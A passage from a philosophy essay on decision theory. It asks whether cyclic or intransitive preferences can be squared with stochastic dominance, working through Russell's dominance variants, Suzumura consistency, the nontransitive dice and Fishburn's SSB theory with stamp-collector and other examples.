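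The threshold version can also fail when the outcomes are completely ranked but there are infinitely many of them. Russell imagines that Sepehr will go to Hell if he eats a forbidden fruit and to Heaven if he refrains. Hell has infinitely many circles and no best one, and Heaven has infinitely many and no worst one. The circles are uncountable, meaning there are too many to list as first, second, third and so on. This makes it possible that, whichever circle of Hell one names, Sepehr is certain to end up somewhere better if he eats the fruit, and whichever circle of Heaven one names, he is certain to end up somewhere worse if he refrains.

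So eating and refraining both have a 100% chance at any threshold in Hell, and both have a 0% chance at any threshold in Heaven. The threshold version therefore implies that going to Hell for certain is at least as good as going to Heaven for certain. The upper-set version avoids this result because the circles of Heaven together form an upward-closed set, which Sepehr has no chance of reaching if he eats the fruit.

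The upper-set version fails in another of Russell's cases. Lexy cares about love and money, but she would not give up any love for any amount of money. Whatever she does, the amount of love in her life will be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. She can pick up a $100 bill from the ground, and obviously she should.

Each upward-closed set in this case contains every outcome with more than some cut-off amount of love and no outcome with less. Money matters only for outcomes exactly at the cut-off, and the chance of landing there is zero. Lexy therefore has the same chance of an outcome in any given set whether or not she takes the money, so the upper-set version implies that leaving it is at least as good as taking it.

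The matching version does not have this implication. For leaving the money to do at least as well in every pair, it would have to give her more love than taking the money does in each pair, to make up for the missing $100. Her average amount of love would then be higher if she left the money, but it is 1/2 either way.

Only Inga's case resembles an ordinary decision, but together with Sepehr's and Lexy's it supports Russell's diagnosis. Russell thinks the purpose of stochastic dominance is to apply dominance reasoning to lotteries when one knows only the probabilities. The matching wording does this directly, whereas the wordings that use thresholds or upward-closed sets do it only when certain mathematical conditions hold, and otherwise give implausible answers.

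This does not prove that matching is the right version for cyclic preferences, because Russell's outcomes are ordered in every case. A defender of cycles could agree with Russell about Inga, Sepehr and Lexy and restrict the matching version to transitive preferences. But restricting the principle just because it conflicts with the preferences in question would be unsatisfying.

### Two definitions of strict dominance

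The matching version also leaves open how to define strict dominance. So far, P has counted as strictly dominating Q if some pairing makes P's outcome never worse than Q's and sometimes better. On Russell's definition, P strictly dominates Q if some pairing makes P's outcome never worse than Q's, but no pairing makes Q's outcome never worse than P's.

The two definitions agree when preferences are transitive and there are finitely many outcomes. Suppose one pairing makes P's outcome never worse than Q's and sometimes better. In any pair where P's outcome is better, that outcome is a threshold that P has a higher chance than Q of reaching. No other pairing can then make Q's outcome never worse, since Q would need at least as high a chance as P of reaching every threshold.

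The definitions give different results for the collector's cycle. The A-or-B lottery and the B-or-C lottery can be paired so that the first never does worse than the second, and also so that the second never does worse than the first. On Russell's definition, neither strictly dominates the other, so the collector should regard them as equally good. No lottery strictly dominates itself either. A for certain still strictly dominates B for certain, because the only possible pairing puts A against B.

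Russell's definition cannot produce a contradiction on its own. It requires her to prefer P to Q only when it does not also imply that Q is at least as good as P. Someone who defends cyclic preferences could therefore adopt it and claim to accept the matching version in full.

That claim would be misleading. Suppose a coin toss decides which stamp the collector gets. One lottery gives her A on heads and B on tails, and another gives her A on heads and C on tails. They differ only on tails, where she prefers B to C, but Russell's definition implies that she should be indifferent between them. The A-or-B lottery is never worse when the outcomes are paired as the coin pairs them. The A-or-C lottery is never worse when its A is paired with the other lottery's B and its C with the other lottery's A. She would have to be indifferent between any two lotteries over the three stamps in which no stamp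 has more than a 50% chance, because a suitable pairing then exists in both directions.

The three-ticket draw leads to the same problem. The shifted draw gives the collector a stamp she prefers on every ticket, but on Russell's definition it is as good as the original, because it gives each stamp the same probability. For ordered outcomes, Russell argues that the weak and strict forms of stochastic dominance are together equivalent to statewise dominance plus the claim that options with the same probabilities are equally good. The equivalence does not hold for cyclic preferences. The collector can avoid the contradiction by using Russell's definition, but she then gives up statewise dominance.

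### Definitions made for intransitive preferences

Economists and mathematicians have also designed versions of stochastic dominance for preferences that may be intransitive. Fishburn (1978), in *Stochastic Dominance Without Transitive Preferences*, objected that the traditional definitions assume transitivity, and proposed one that does not. His definition applies to any preferences that rank every pair of outcomes, transitive or not, and to any strict preferences in which the agent never prefers both x to y and y to x. The collector's cycle fits both descriptions. When preferences are transitive, Fishburn's definition is equivalent to the usual one, so people who accept stochastic dominance for money could accept his definition without changing their minds about any choice between money lotteries.

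Whitt (1979), in *Comparing Probability Measures on a Set with an Intransitive Preference Relation*, pointed out that if preferences among outcomes are intransitive, Fishburn's dominance relation is intransitive too. To get a transitive ranking of lotteries, Whitt proposed making the preferences transitive first and then applying ordinary stochastic dominance. The two extreme versions of this approach are what Whitt called strong stochastic dominance, which treats any two outcomes in the same cycle as unranked, and weak stochastic dominance, which treats them as equally good.

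The difference is easiest to see with a fourth stamp, D, which the collector likes less than A, B and C. Whitt's two extremes give different results in both comparisons below.

| Comparison | If A, B and C are unranked | If A, B and C are equally good |
|---|---|---|
| 90% A and 10% D, against 10% B and 90% D | Neither dominates | The lottery with A dominates |
| 90% C and 10% D, against 89% B and 11% D | Neither dominates | The lottery with C dominates |

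Strong dominance fails to favor the lottery with A in the first comparison, although that lottery offers a much better chance of avoiding D and she prefers A to B in any case. This is because it treats A and B as unranked, so a higher chance of A cannot make up for a lower chance of B. In the second comparison, weak dominance requires her to give up an 89% chance of B for a 90% chance of C, although she prefers B to C and may care about that far more than about the extra percentage point. Both principles go wrong because they ignore her preferences within the cycle.

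Whitt showed that Fishburn's definition lies between these extremes. But almost any ranking of lotteries over A, B and C alone would also lie between them. If the three stamps are unranked, each lottery dominates only itself, and if they are equally good, all lotteries tie.

Fishburn and Whitt both compare probability distributions, so they treat the original and the shifted draw as the same lottery. The collector can use their definitions to rank different lotteries over her stamps, but she cannot use them to justify paying a dollar for the shift on the grounds that it improves every ticket.

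## Which intransitive preferences the argument reaches

The stamp collector has a strict cycle, but preferences can be intransitive without one. The coffee drinker with 1,000 cups has no strict cycle, and someone who prefers A to B and B to C may have no view about how A compares with C. If there are finitely many possible outcomes, a short theorem shows that the argument applies exactly when the agent's preferences among outcomes contain a weak cycle, since the matching version of stochastic dominance leads to a contradiction in just those cases.

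A contradiction here means that the matching version implies both that some lottery P is better than a lottery Q and that Q is at least as good as P. P and Q may be the same lottery, as in the three-ticket draw.

### Why weak cycles are the whole problem

The shift used on the three-ticket draw turns any weak cycle into a contradiction. In an even draw for the 1,000 cups of coffee, the shift replaces the sweetest cup with the unsweetened one, which the drinker clearly prefers. It also adds a grain of sugar to each of the other cups, which makes no difference to her. No ticket is worse and one is better, but the draw still offers the same cups at the same odds, so it dominates itself.

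The other half of the theorem is that only a weak cycle can cause this problem. Suppose one pairing of outcomes shows that P is better than Q, and another shows that Q is at least as good as P. For each pair of outcomes, we can draw an arrow from the outcome of the lottery its pairing favors to the outcome of the other lottery, with a width equal to the pair's probability. The two stamp lotteries that dominate each other, an even chance of A or B and an even chance of B or C, give four arrows.

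| Pairing | Arrows | Width of each |
|---|---|---|
| A-or-B lottery on the better side | A → B and B → C | 1/2 |
| B-or-C lottery on the better side | C → A and B → B | 1/2 |

The arrows form a loop from A to B to C and back to A, plus an arrow from B to itself. Every such case must contain loops, because the total width of the arrows arriving at each outcome equals the total width of those leaving it. In the first pairing, the arrows leaving an outcome add up to its probability in P, and those arriving add up to its probability in Q. In the second pairing the reverse holds, so across both pairings each total is the outcome's probability in P plus its probability in Q.

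Any balanced flow of this kind can be split into loops. A path that starts at any arrow and follows arrows forward can always continue, because whatever arrives at an outcome must also leave it. Since there are finitely many outcomes, the path eventually returns to one it has already visited, which completes a loop. Subtracting the width of the loop's thinnest arrow from every arrow in the loop removes at least one arrow and leaves the remaining flow balanced. Repeating these steps eventually removes every arrow.

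Every arrow therefore belongs to some loop. Each arrow runs from one outcome to another that the agent thinks is no better, and at least one arrow marks a strict preference, because P's outcome is sometimes better than Q's. The loop containing that arrow is a weak cycle.

The proof also covers longer chains, such as P dominating Q, Q dominating R and R dominating P, because the three pairings together still balance. An agent whose preferences contain no weak cycle can therefore follow every ranking the matching version requires without ranking options in a cycle.

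### Suzumura consistency

In 1976, the economist Kotaro Suzumura introduced the condition that preferences contain no weak cycle. Economists now call this condition Suzumura consistency. It is weaker than transitivity but stronger than acyclicity, which excludes only strict cycles (Bossert and Suzumura 2009, *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*).

Suzumura proved that preferences are consistent in this sense exactly when one can extend them to a complete and transitive ranking. The extension fills in the missing comparisons and keeps every existing preference and tie. Lahiri (2002) gives a short proof for the finite case in *A Simple Proof of Suzumura's Extension Theorem for Finite Domains With Applications*.

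That result gives a second way to prove the harder half of the theorem. We can number the outcomes from the bottom of the extended ranking to the top, with equal numbers for ties, and treat the numbers as utilities. If some pairing shows that P dominates Q, then P's utility is at least as high as Q's in every pair and higher in some, so P has the higher expected utility. Dominance therefore cannot form a cycle, because expected utilities are ordinary numbers and "higher than" cannot form a cycle among numbers.

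Bossert and Suzumura also observe that consistency is exactly what an agent needs to avoid a money pump, provided she is willing to trade for anything she considers at least as good. The argument from stochastic dominance therefore applies to exactly the same preferences as the money pump.

For an agent who ranks every pair of outcomes, Suzumura consistency is equivalent to transitivity. Suppose she judges A at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, but does not judge A at least as good as C. Since she ranks every pair, she must prefer C to A, so her preferences form a weak cycle. The argument therefore applies to every intransitive agent with complete preferences.

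### Ties and unranked pairs

An agent who leaves some pairs unranked can be intransitive without having a weak cycle. The table gives the main patterns for three outcomes.

| Preferences | Strict cycle | Weak cycle | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C, C over A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A over B, B over C, A and C equally good | No | Yes | Yes |
| A and B equally good, B and C equally good, A over C | No | Yes | Yes |
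| A over B, B over C, A and C unranked | No | No | No |
| A and B equally good, B and C equally good, A and C unranked | No | No | No |

The third row is the coffee drinker's pattern, and the verdict on her may seem harsh. The example comes from the psychologist Duncan Luce, and Bossert and Suzumura (2014), in *Expected utility without full transitivity*, consider it a powerful argument against requiring indifference to be transitive. People can't perceive very small differences, and it is odd to call them irrational for that.

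She could try to avoid the contradiction by accepting a weaker form of dominance, on which one lottery is better than another only if its outcome is better in every pair. Every arrow in the proof then represents a strict preference, so a contradiction arises exactly when there is a strict cycle. The collector and Quinn's self-torturer would still contradict themselves, but the drinker would not.

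This escape probably fails. If she is truly indifferent between neighbouring cups, a penny should be enough to make her prefer the sweeter one. With a penny added for each extra grain, she would prefer every cup to the one before it. She would presumably still prefer the first cup to the last one with $9.99, which gives her a strict cycle much like the self-torturer's. If a penny would not make her prefer the sweeter cup, that suggests the neighbouring cups were unranked for her. In that case she has no weak cycle, and the argument never applied to her.

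A defender of cyclic preferences could similarly retreat to the fourth row. Fred, for instance, could keep his preferences for spaghetti over pizza and for saltimbocca over spaghetti, and decline to rank pizza against saltimbocca. The self-torturer would have to give up more. He would have to stop preferring the device off with no money to setting 1,000 with $10,000,000, and given how much pain he is in at that setting, this preference is about as clear as any preference can be. The same goes for every other high setting at which he would give the money back.

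The position in the fourth row is also harder to defend than the table suggests. Someone who holds it might be offered a choice between two lotteries, one with an even chance of A or B and the other with an even chance of B or C. She prefers A to B and B to C, so when the outcomes are paired that way the first lottery is better, and the matching version requires her to prefer it. But both lotteries give an even chance of B, so they differ only in whether the other outcome is A or C, which she does not rank. If a chance that two lotteries share should make no difference to how they compare, she has to prefer A to C. She can leave A and C unranked only by rejecting that principle, which is one of the most disputed in decision theory.

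### Gambles on three dice

The theorem is about preferences among outcomes. A person can have transitive preferences among outcomes and still have cyclic preferences among lotteries. Suppose a gambler prefers more money to less and may roll one of three dice, which pay the number shown in dollars. Each die has three different numbers, each on two of its six faces.

| Die | Numbers | Average |
|---|---|---|
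| White | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |
| Black | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
| Grey | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

Rolling White and Black together gives nine equally likely combinations. White's 9 beats all three of Black's numbers, while its 2 and 4 each beat only the 1, so White wins with probability 5/9. Black beats Grey with the same probability, because its 8 beats everything on Grey and its 6 beats the 3 and the 5. Grey also beats White with probability 5/9, because its 5 and 7 both beat the 2 and the 4, and its 3 beats the 2.

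Under the most-probable-winner rule, the gambler prefers whichever lottery is more likely to give the better result when the two are drawn independently. She therefore prefers White to Black, Black to Grey and Grey to White. Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong (2022), in *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences*, call this intransitivity the Steinhaus-Trybula paradox, after two mathematicians who published on it in 1959. They also suggest that someone might follow the rule because it picks the option she is less likely to regret.

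*On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons* (Rubinstein and Segal, 2012) gives an example of the cycle in which one option is a sure outcome, so the cycle does not depend on unusual dice.

| Option | Beats | With probability |
|---|---|---|
| $2 for certain | the next option | 2/3 |
| $4 with probability 1/3, otherwise $1 | the next option | 5/9 |
| $3 with probability 2/3, otherwise nothing | $2 for certain | 2/3 |

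Rubinstein and Segal cite a proof that, in such a cycle of three independent lotteries, the smallest of the three winning probabilities is at most (√5 − 1)/2, or about 61.8%. Changing the chance of $4 in their example to 38.2% and the chance of $3 to 61.8% brings all three winning probabilities to that limit.

None of this conflicts with stochastic dominance over money. No die dominates another: White, for example, is more likely than Black to pay at least $9 but less likely to pay at least $6. When one lottery does dominate another, the most-probable-winner rule always favours it. Brandt and colleagues attribute this to a result Fishburn published in 1984, and the matching version makes it easy to see why it holds.

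Suppose P dominates Q. Then one can produce P by taking a copy of Q and sometimes raising its prize. Before any prize is raised, the copy and Q are equally likely to beat each other. Raising prizes can turn the copy's losses into ties or wins, and its ties into wins, but never the reverse. It must also turn some ties into wins. For example, if the copy's $3 is sometimes raised to $4, there is some chance that Q yields $3 at the same time, and the raise turns that tie into a win. P is therefore more likely to beat Q than to lose to it.

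So the gambler can accept every version of stochastic dominance for money and keep her cyclic preferences. Other rules allow this too. *Stochastic dominance in nonlinear utility theory* (1989) applies stochastic dominance to a general model of choice under risk in which preferences among lotteries may be intransitive.

In *The voting paradox … with a single voter?* (2019), the economists David Butler and Pavlo Blavatskyy consider several arguments against cyclic choice and conclude that such preferences can be rational. They compare the gambler to a democratic society. In the voting paradox, each voter has a transitive ranking of the candidates, but majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. With the dice, the 27 possible results of rolling all three correspond to the voters, and each result ranks the dice by the numbers they show. White ranks above Black in 15 of the 27 results, Black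 above Grey in 15, and Grey above White in 15.

The comparison with voting explains how a sensible procedure can produce a cycle, but it also shows that the procedure ignores how much better one outcome is than another. Societies count votes partly because it is hard to measure how much more one voter cares than another. The gambler has no such difficulty with her own dollars. Yet under the rule she should take a certain $2 over a gamble with a 49% chance of $1 million and a 51% chance of $1, because the $2 is slightly more likely to be the larger amount.

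Respecting dominance in each choice also does not protect her over a series of choices. If she starts with White, she will pay a cent to exchange it for Grey, another to exchange Grey for Black, and a third to exchange Black for White. Since the dice pay whole dollars, the cents never change which die wins. She ends up with White less three cents, which White dominates, so she would have refused that exchange if offered it directly.

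Ties can also lead to a dominated option, without any fees. In an example adapted from Brandt and colleagues, the rule ranks $3 for certain equal to an even chance of $4 or $1, and ranks that gamble equal to an even chance of $3 or $2. But $3 for certain dominates the second gamble. Rubinstein and Segal describe a further problem. Someone offered all three options in a cycle at once will prefer one of the others to whichever she picks.

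These objections to the gambler's preferences are separate from the argument from stochastic dominance, which applies to her only if the dice themselves count as prizes.

### When a gamble counts as a prize

Suppose the gambler draws one of three tickets, each of which entitles her to roll a die.

| | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original draw | White | Black | Grey |
| Shifted draw | Grey | White | Black |

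She prefers the shifted draw's die on every ticket. So if the matching version applies to dice as well as dollars, the draw dominates itself, as it did for the stamp collector.

Unlike the collector, the gambler can say that she cares about the money and that a die is only a way of getting it. Both draws give her a 1/9 chance of each amount from $1 to $9, so by her own rule they are equally good. The matching version, as she accepts it, ranks lotteries by their final results, which do not include the right to roll a die.

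Her critic can reply that dominance reasoning seems just as sound at the earlier stage, before the outcome of her ticket is settled. Like the collector, she will want to exchange whatever it brings.

The extended matching version matters because it leads to the independence axiom of expected utility theory, provided the agent also treats a gamble over gambles as equivalent to a single gamble with the same overall chances. The axiom says that if lottery A is better than lottery B, then a mixture of A with any third lottery C is better than a mixture of B with C in the same proportions. To see how this follows, suppose she prefers A to B, and is offered two coin tosses. The first gives her A on heads and C on tails, and the second gives her B on heads and C on tails. If we pair A with B and C with itself, the first toss gives her something better half the time and the same thing otherwise,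 so the extended matching version requires her to prefer it. The same reasoning works for any other probability of getting A rather than C.

The gambler violates this axiom. She prefers White to Black. To see the violation, we can mix each with an even chance of rolling Grey instead and compare the two mixtures by her rule.

| First mixture rolls | Second mixture rolls | First wins | Second wins | Tie |
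|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | Black | 5/9 | 4/9 | 0 |
| White | Grey | 4/9 | 5/9 | 0 |
| Grey | Black | 4/9 | 5/9 | 0 |
| Grey | Grey | 3/9 | 3/9 | 3/9 |
| Average of the four | | 16/36 | 17/36 | 3/36 |

The mixture with Black is now more likely to win, so she prefers it, even though she prefers White to Black. An argument that assumes independence therefore assumes something she already rejects.

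Many people who reject cyclic preferences also reject the independence axiom. In a famous example from the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. In each choice, the two options share an 89% chance of the same result, which is $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. Without that shared part, both choices are between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million with a 1% chance of nothing. The independence axiom therefore requires the same preference both times, whereas stochastic dominance over money allows either preference in each choice.

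One way to reduce the conflict is to replace transitivity with Suzumura consistency in a version of expected utility theory, as Bossert and Suzumura do in their 2014 paper. The agent may then leave some gambles unranked that the standard theory requires her to rank. At least one of the two troublesome preferences disappears, but not everyone who has both will agree that she ought to give one up.

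Independence would not be enough to refute the gambler. Hara, Ok and Riella (2019), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, show that preferences can satisfy the axiom without being transitive. The axiom replaces one prize at a time. Starting from the original draw, it implies that the draw improves when Grey replaces White on ticket 1, again when White replaces Black on ticket 2, and again when Black replaces Grey on ticket 3. The final draw gives the same chances as the original, so these judgements form a cycle among three draws. This is a contradiction only for someone who already accepts transitivity for lotteries. The extended matching version reaches a contradiction without that assumption because it replaces all three dice in a single comparison, which makes it a stronger premise than independence.

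The person from the fourth row of the earlier table is in a similar position. She prefers the A-or-B lottery to the B-or-C lottery. To derive a preference for A over C from this, a critic needs the converse of the independence axiom, which allows removing the shared chance of B from both lotteries. Economists often build this converse into the axiom, but it doesn't follow from stochastic dominance over outcomes.

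The gambler's answer does not work for Fred's cycle among three dishes, because Baumann's explanation of the cycle does not involve any risk. The argument would not apply to Fred if the dishes were really lotteries over more basic experiences that he ranks transitively. Defenders of cycles among ordinary goods might hope to say this, since few goods are final results. A career is a gamble, and even a restaurant meal may disappoint. But Fred knows how each dish tastes and what it costs, and he would have the same preferences if every meal were guaranteed. The self-torturer, too, has tried the high settings and knows exactly how they feel.

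## Keeping cyclic preferences by judging lotteries on probabilities alone

Fred and the self-torturer can't say that their prizes are really gambles, so anyone who defends their preferences has to reject one of the two principles that conflict in the three-ticket draw. A defender could keep the relabelling principle and reject statewise dominance. On this view, the collector in the Easy Lottery should keep her dollar, because paying would only buy her the same chances of the same stamps.

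### Why only the chances might matter

Before the draw, the collector doesn't know which ticket will come up. The philosopher Ralf Bader remarks that what matters at that point is what might happen, and the shift doesn't change what might happen or how likely it is. Christopher Meacham makes the corresponding claim that options with equal lotteries are equally choiceworthy.

A variation on the Easy Lottery supports them. Suppose the organiser has two drums, each holding one ticket for each stamp. Drawing from the left drum is free, and drawing from the right costs a dollar. It would be silly to pay for the right drum. Even a firm believer in statewise dominance can agree, because the two drums are independent and the right one might well produce the worse stamp.

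In the Easy Lottery, both draws use the same drum. That affects only which stamp the collector would have won if she had chosen differently, not which stamps she can win or her chances of winning them. The argument against her already assumes that she doesn't care about that. So if the dollar is wasted when there are two drums, it seems to be wasted when there is one.

### Scoring pairs of outcomes

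The relabelling principle implies that equal lotteries tie, but it doesn't rank unequal ones. A defender of cyclic preferences can rank those using skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) theory, which Fishburn published in 1982.

Expected utility theory gives each outcome a number. SSB theory instead gives a number to each pair of outcomes, written φ(x, y), which measures how strongly the agent prefers x to y. The score is positive if she prefers x, negative if she prefers y and zero if she is indifferent. Reversing the pair reverses the sign:

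φ(y, x) = −φ(x, y).

This rule is the "skew-symmetric" part of the name. It implies that every outcome scores zero against itself.

To compare lottery P with lottery Q, the theory takes every outcome x that P could yield and every outcome y that Q could yield, and weights the score of each pair by the two probabilities multiplied together:

φ(P, Q) = the sum, over all x and y, of P(x) × Q(y) × φ(x, y).

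The agent should prefer P if the total is positive and Q if it is negative. Each pair's weight is its probability when the lotteries are drawn independently, as with the two drums. The theory uses these weights even when the lotteries are connected.

"Bilinear" means that the score of a mixture is the average of the scores of its parts, whichever side of the comparison the mixture is on. *Totally Convex Preferences for Gambles* notes that assuming this for one side is enough. The sign rule then implies it for the other, because comparing P with a mixture is the reverse of comparing the mixture with P.

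Two familiar ways of comparing lotteries are special cases of this formula. If each outcome has a utility u and φ(x, y) is always u(x) − u(y), the formula gives the difference between the two expected utilities. If φ(x, y) is 1 whenever the agent prefers x and −1 whenever she prefers y, it gives P's chance of winning minus Q's, which is the most-probable-winner rule that the gambler applied to her dice. Brandt and colleagues mention this connection and add that even this simple rule is hard for people to apply because it requires multiplying probabilities. Comparing two draws over all 1,001 settings of the self-torturer's dial would require more than a million multiplications.

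The theory also permits the two choices in Allais's example, which expected utility theory forbids. Suppose $5 million scores 1 against $1 million, $1 million scores 11 against nothing, and $5 million scores 13 against nothing. In the first choice, the certain $1 million beats the gamble by

0.01 × 11 − 0.10 × 1 = 0.01.

In the second, the 10% chance of $5 million beats the 11% chance of $1 million by

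0.011 × 1 + 0.089 × 13 − 0.099 × 11 = 0.079.

Under expected utility theory, the score of $5 million against nothing would have to be 12, the sum of the other two scores. The second total would then be −0.01, and the agent would have to choose the 11% chance of $1 million.

Scores that need not add up also allow cyclic preferences. Baumann's net gains for Fred, 0.299 for each step up the menu and 0.199 for going from saltimbocca back to pizza, can serve as pair scores unchanged. No utilities for the three dishes could produce these scores, because utility differences around a cycle always sum to zero.

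### The fruit lotteries and the stamps

In Carlsmith's fruit example, let each step in the cycle score 1, and let apples against pears and oranges against grapes each score 0. Lottery I (apples or pears) and lottery II (oranges or grapes) give four possible pairs, each with a weight of 1/4.

| Lottery I | Lottery II | Score for lottery I |
|---|---|---|
| apples | oranges | 1 |
| apples | grapes | −1 |
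| pears | oranges | −1 |
| pears | grapes | 1 |

The scores average to zero, so the two lotteries are equally good. The matching version produced a contradiction here because it allowed either the two pairs that favour lottery I or the two that favour lottery II to be used, while SSB theory always uses all four.

Carlsmith asked which lottery someone with these preferences would pick. Under the theory, she may pick either if the scores are equal. If her preference for apples over oranges is three times as strong as the others, lottery I wins by (3 − 1 − 1 + 1)/4, or 1/2.

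The theory also ranks an even chance of A or B against an even chance of B or C, two lotteries that dominated each other under the matching version. If each preference in the stamp collector's cycle has a score of 1, A scores 1 against B and −1 against C, while B scores 0 against itself and 1 against C. The average is 1/4, so she should prefer the A-or-B lottery. She should prefer the B-or-C lottery only if her preference for C over A is stronger than her other two preferences combined.

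### Fishburn's axioms

Fishburn proved that an agent's preferences among lotteries fit the formula exactly when they satisfy three axioms. In the table, p ≻ q means that she prefers p to q, p ≿ q that she finds p at least as good as q, and p ∼ q that she is indifferent between them. The expression λp + (1 − λ)r is the lottery that gives p with probability λ and r otherwise, where 0 < λ < 1.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
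|---|---|---|
| Continuity | If q comes between p and r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q. | If p ≻ q and q ≻ r, then q ∼ λp + (1 − λ)r for some λ. |
| Dominance | If p is better than q and at least as good as r, it is better than any mixture of them. | If p ≻ q and p ≿ r, then p ≻ λq + (1 − λ)r for every λ. |
| Symmetry | If q lies midway between p and r, swapping p and r leaves the point of indifference where it was. | If p ≻ q, q ≻ r, p ≻ r and q ∼ ½p + ½r, then λp + (1 − λ)r ∼ ½p + ½q exactly when λr + (1 − λ)p ∼ ½r + ½q. |

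The dominance axiom has two further clauses. If q is better than p and r is at least as good as p, then any mixture of q and r is better than p. If p ties with both q and r, it also ties with every mixture of them.

Continuity applies even within a cycle. The collector prefers A to B and B to C, so some mixture of A and C must be as good to her as B, although she prefers C to A. If the scores are equal, that mixture gives an even chance of each.

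Symmetry is the least intuitive of the three axioms. Suppose someone values money in proportion to its amount, so $50 is midway between $100 and nothing. To her, a 75% chance of $100 is as good as an even chance of $100 or $50, because both are worth $75 on average. If we swap $100 and nothing, a 75% chance of nothing (and otherwise $100) is as good as an even chance of nothing or $50, because both are worth $25 on average. Symmetry requires the probability, here 75%, to be the same in both comparisons. Without this axiom, P's score against Q would not have to be the exact reverse of Q's score against P.

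The list contains neither transitivity nor the independence axiom. The dominance axiom is much weaker than statewise dominance, because it applies only when a lottery p does well against every possible result of a mixture. If the collector liked a fourth stamp better than each of A, B and C, the axiom would require her to prefer it to any draw among the three. But it doesn't apply when each ticket's new prize beats only the old prize on the same ticket.

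### Why the theory refuses to pay

When the shift is free, the original and shifted three-ticket draws are the same lottery P. The sign rule requires φ(P, P) to equal −φ(P, P), so it must be zero. The theory therefore implies indifference between the two draws, however strong the collector's other preferences are.

The Easy Lottery adds a one-dollar fee. Suppose each step in the cycle scores 1, and having a dollar less lowers a stamp's score by 0.1 in every comparison. The rows below show what the collector could have if she pays, and the columns show what she could have if she doesn't.

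| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, less $1 | −0.1 | 0.9 | −1.1 |
| B, less $1 | −1.1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| C, less $1 | 0.9 | −1.1 | −0.1 |

The nine scores add up to −0.9, and each has a weight of 1/9, so paying scores −0.1. The gains and losses between stamps cancel out, leaving only the cost of the dollar, so she should refuse. Other numbers would give the same result, as long as having a dollar less makes every comparison less favourable.

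Statewise dominance uses only the three scores of 0.9, which belong to the pairs that the tickets join: C with A, A with B, and B with C.

An agent who follows SSB theory still respects stochastic dominance for money if a larger amount never scores worse than a smaller one against any third amount. As with the gambler's rule, raising prizes in a copy of a lottery can then only improve the copy's score against the original.

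Stamps in a cycle can't meet this condition. The collector prefers A to B, but A scores −1 against C, while B scores 1. Replacing B with A therefore improves a lottery in comparison with B but worsens it in comparison with C. In this sense the theory has a principled reason for treating stamps differently from dollars. That would answer the complaint that defenders of cycles restrict the matching version only because it causes them trouble. Critics may still doubt the reason, since it depends on comparing the new prize with stamps that the same ticket could never have carried.

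### Choosing from a whole cycle

SSB theory compares options two at a time, so it does not remove the paralysis that Rubinstein and Segal describe when the collector can choose any one of A, B and C.

Fishburn's answer is to let her choose at random. He showed that any finite set of options has some mixture that none of them beats. To see why, imagine a game in which two players each name an option without seeing the other's choice, and the second then pays the first the score of the first player's option against the second's. Rock-paper-scissors is a game of this kind, and a player who picks each move with probability one third cannot be exploited. The game is fair because both players have the same options and swapping the two options reverses the sign of the score. It follows from a theorem of John von Neumann's that each player has a mixture that does not lose on average to any option.

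The same idea can serve as a voting rule when majorities form a cycle. One candidate's score against another is the number of voters who prefer the first minus the number who prefer the second, and the winner is drawn from a lottery that no other lottery beats. Fishburn proposed these "maximal lotteries" in 1984, and Brandt and colleagues report that the method is known in France as randomised Condorcet voting.

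For three options in a cycle, each option's share of the mixture is proportional to the score of the preference between the other two. In an example of Williamson's, two of the preferences in the cycle have a score of 10 and the third has a score of 100. If the third is the preference for A over B, the mixture gives A and B a chance of 1/12 each and C a chance of 10/12. A check of this mixture is in the table below.

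| Option | Against A (1/12) | Against B (1/12) | Against C (10/12) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100/12 | −100/12 | 0 |
| B | −100/12 | 0 | 100/12 | 0 |
| C | 10/12 | −10/12 | 0 | 0 |

An equal chance of each stamp would not work here, because A would beat that mixture by (100 − 10)/3, or 30.

It is odd that A and B have the same share. The collector's preference for A over B is ten times as strong as her other preferences in the cycle, and A loses only to C, by a small margin. Anyone choosing sensibly among the three would surely give A more weight than B. The mixture can't, because B has to be just likely enough to offset A's disadvantage against C. Fred would get similarly strange advice about lunch. His scores give him a 37.5% chance of pizza, 25% of spaghetti and 37.5% of saltimbocca, so he is least likely to eat the dish in the middle of his menu.

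The table also shows that every stamp ties with the mixture. A lottery's score is an average of the scores of its prizes, so every lottery over the three stamps ties with the mixture too. The mixture is therefore unbeaten, but the collector never prefers it to what she already has. Choosing it requires a further rule that she should choose something unbeaten if she can.

In any case, a series of improvements may not lead to an unbeaten option. Brandt and colleagues prove a result of this kind for groups whose members compare lotteries by the most-probable-winner rule. In their example, with eight voters and five alternatives, the group starts with a particular lottery and may move only to lotteries that some voter prefers and no voter likes less. No sequence of these moves reaches a lottery that can't be improved in the same way.

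Random choice also has practical limits. The collector needs a device with the right probabilities, and some decisions don't allow one. Even when she has a device, she has to accept its result. If it gives her C while all three stamps are still in front of her, she will prefer B to C, and the theory will no longer support choosing C. Running the device again doesn't help, because whichever stamp it picks, she will prefer one of the others.

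Williamson also objects to relying on such mixtures, and has his own rule for choosing from a cycle, called Proxy Choice. But any rule that leaves the collector with one of the three stamps will leave her with one she would exchange for another if she could.

### Refusing what she will want on every ticket

The most serious objection to judging lotteries by their probabilities arises even in a choice between two options. In the Easy Lottery, the collector knows that whichever ticket comes up, she will prefer the result of paying, yet she refuses to pay.

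This is a much stranger attitude than indifference between the Blue and Green tickets, since nobody can tell before the toss which of those will turn out better. The collector can already tell, from what she knows about the draw, that she will wish she had paid.

Her calculation makes the refusal look worse. Of the nine comparisons in the table for the Easy Lottery, only the three with a score of 0.9 can occur, and all three favour paying. The other six pair stamps from two different tickets. She knows that only one ticket will come up, yet including these impossible pairs turns the result against paying.

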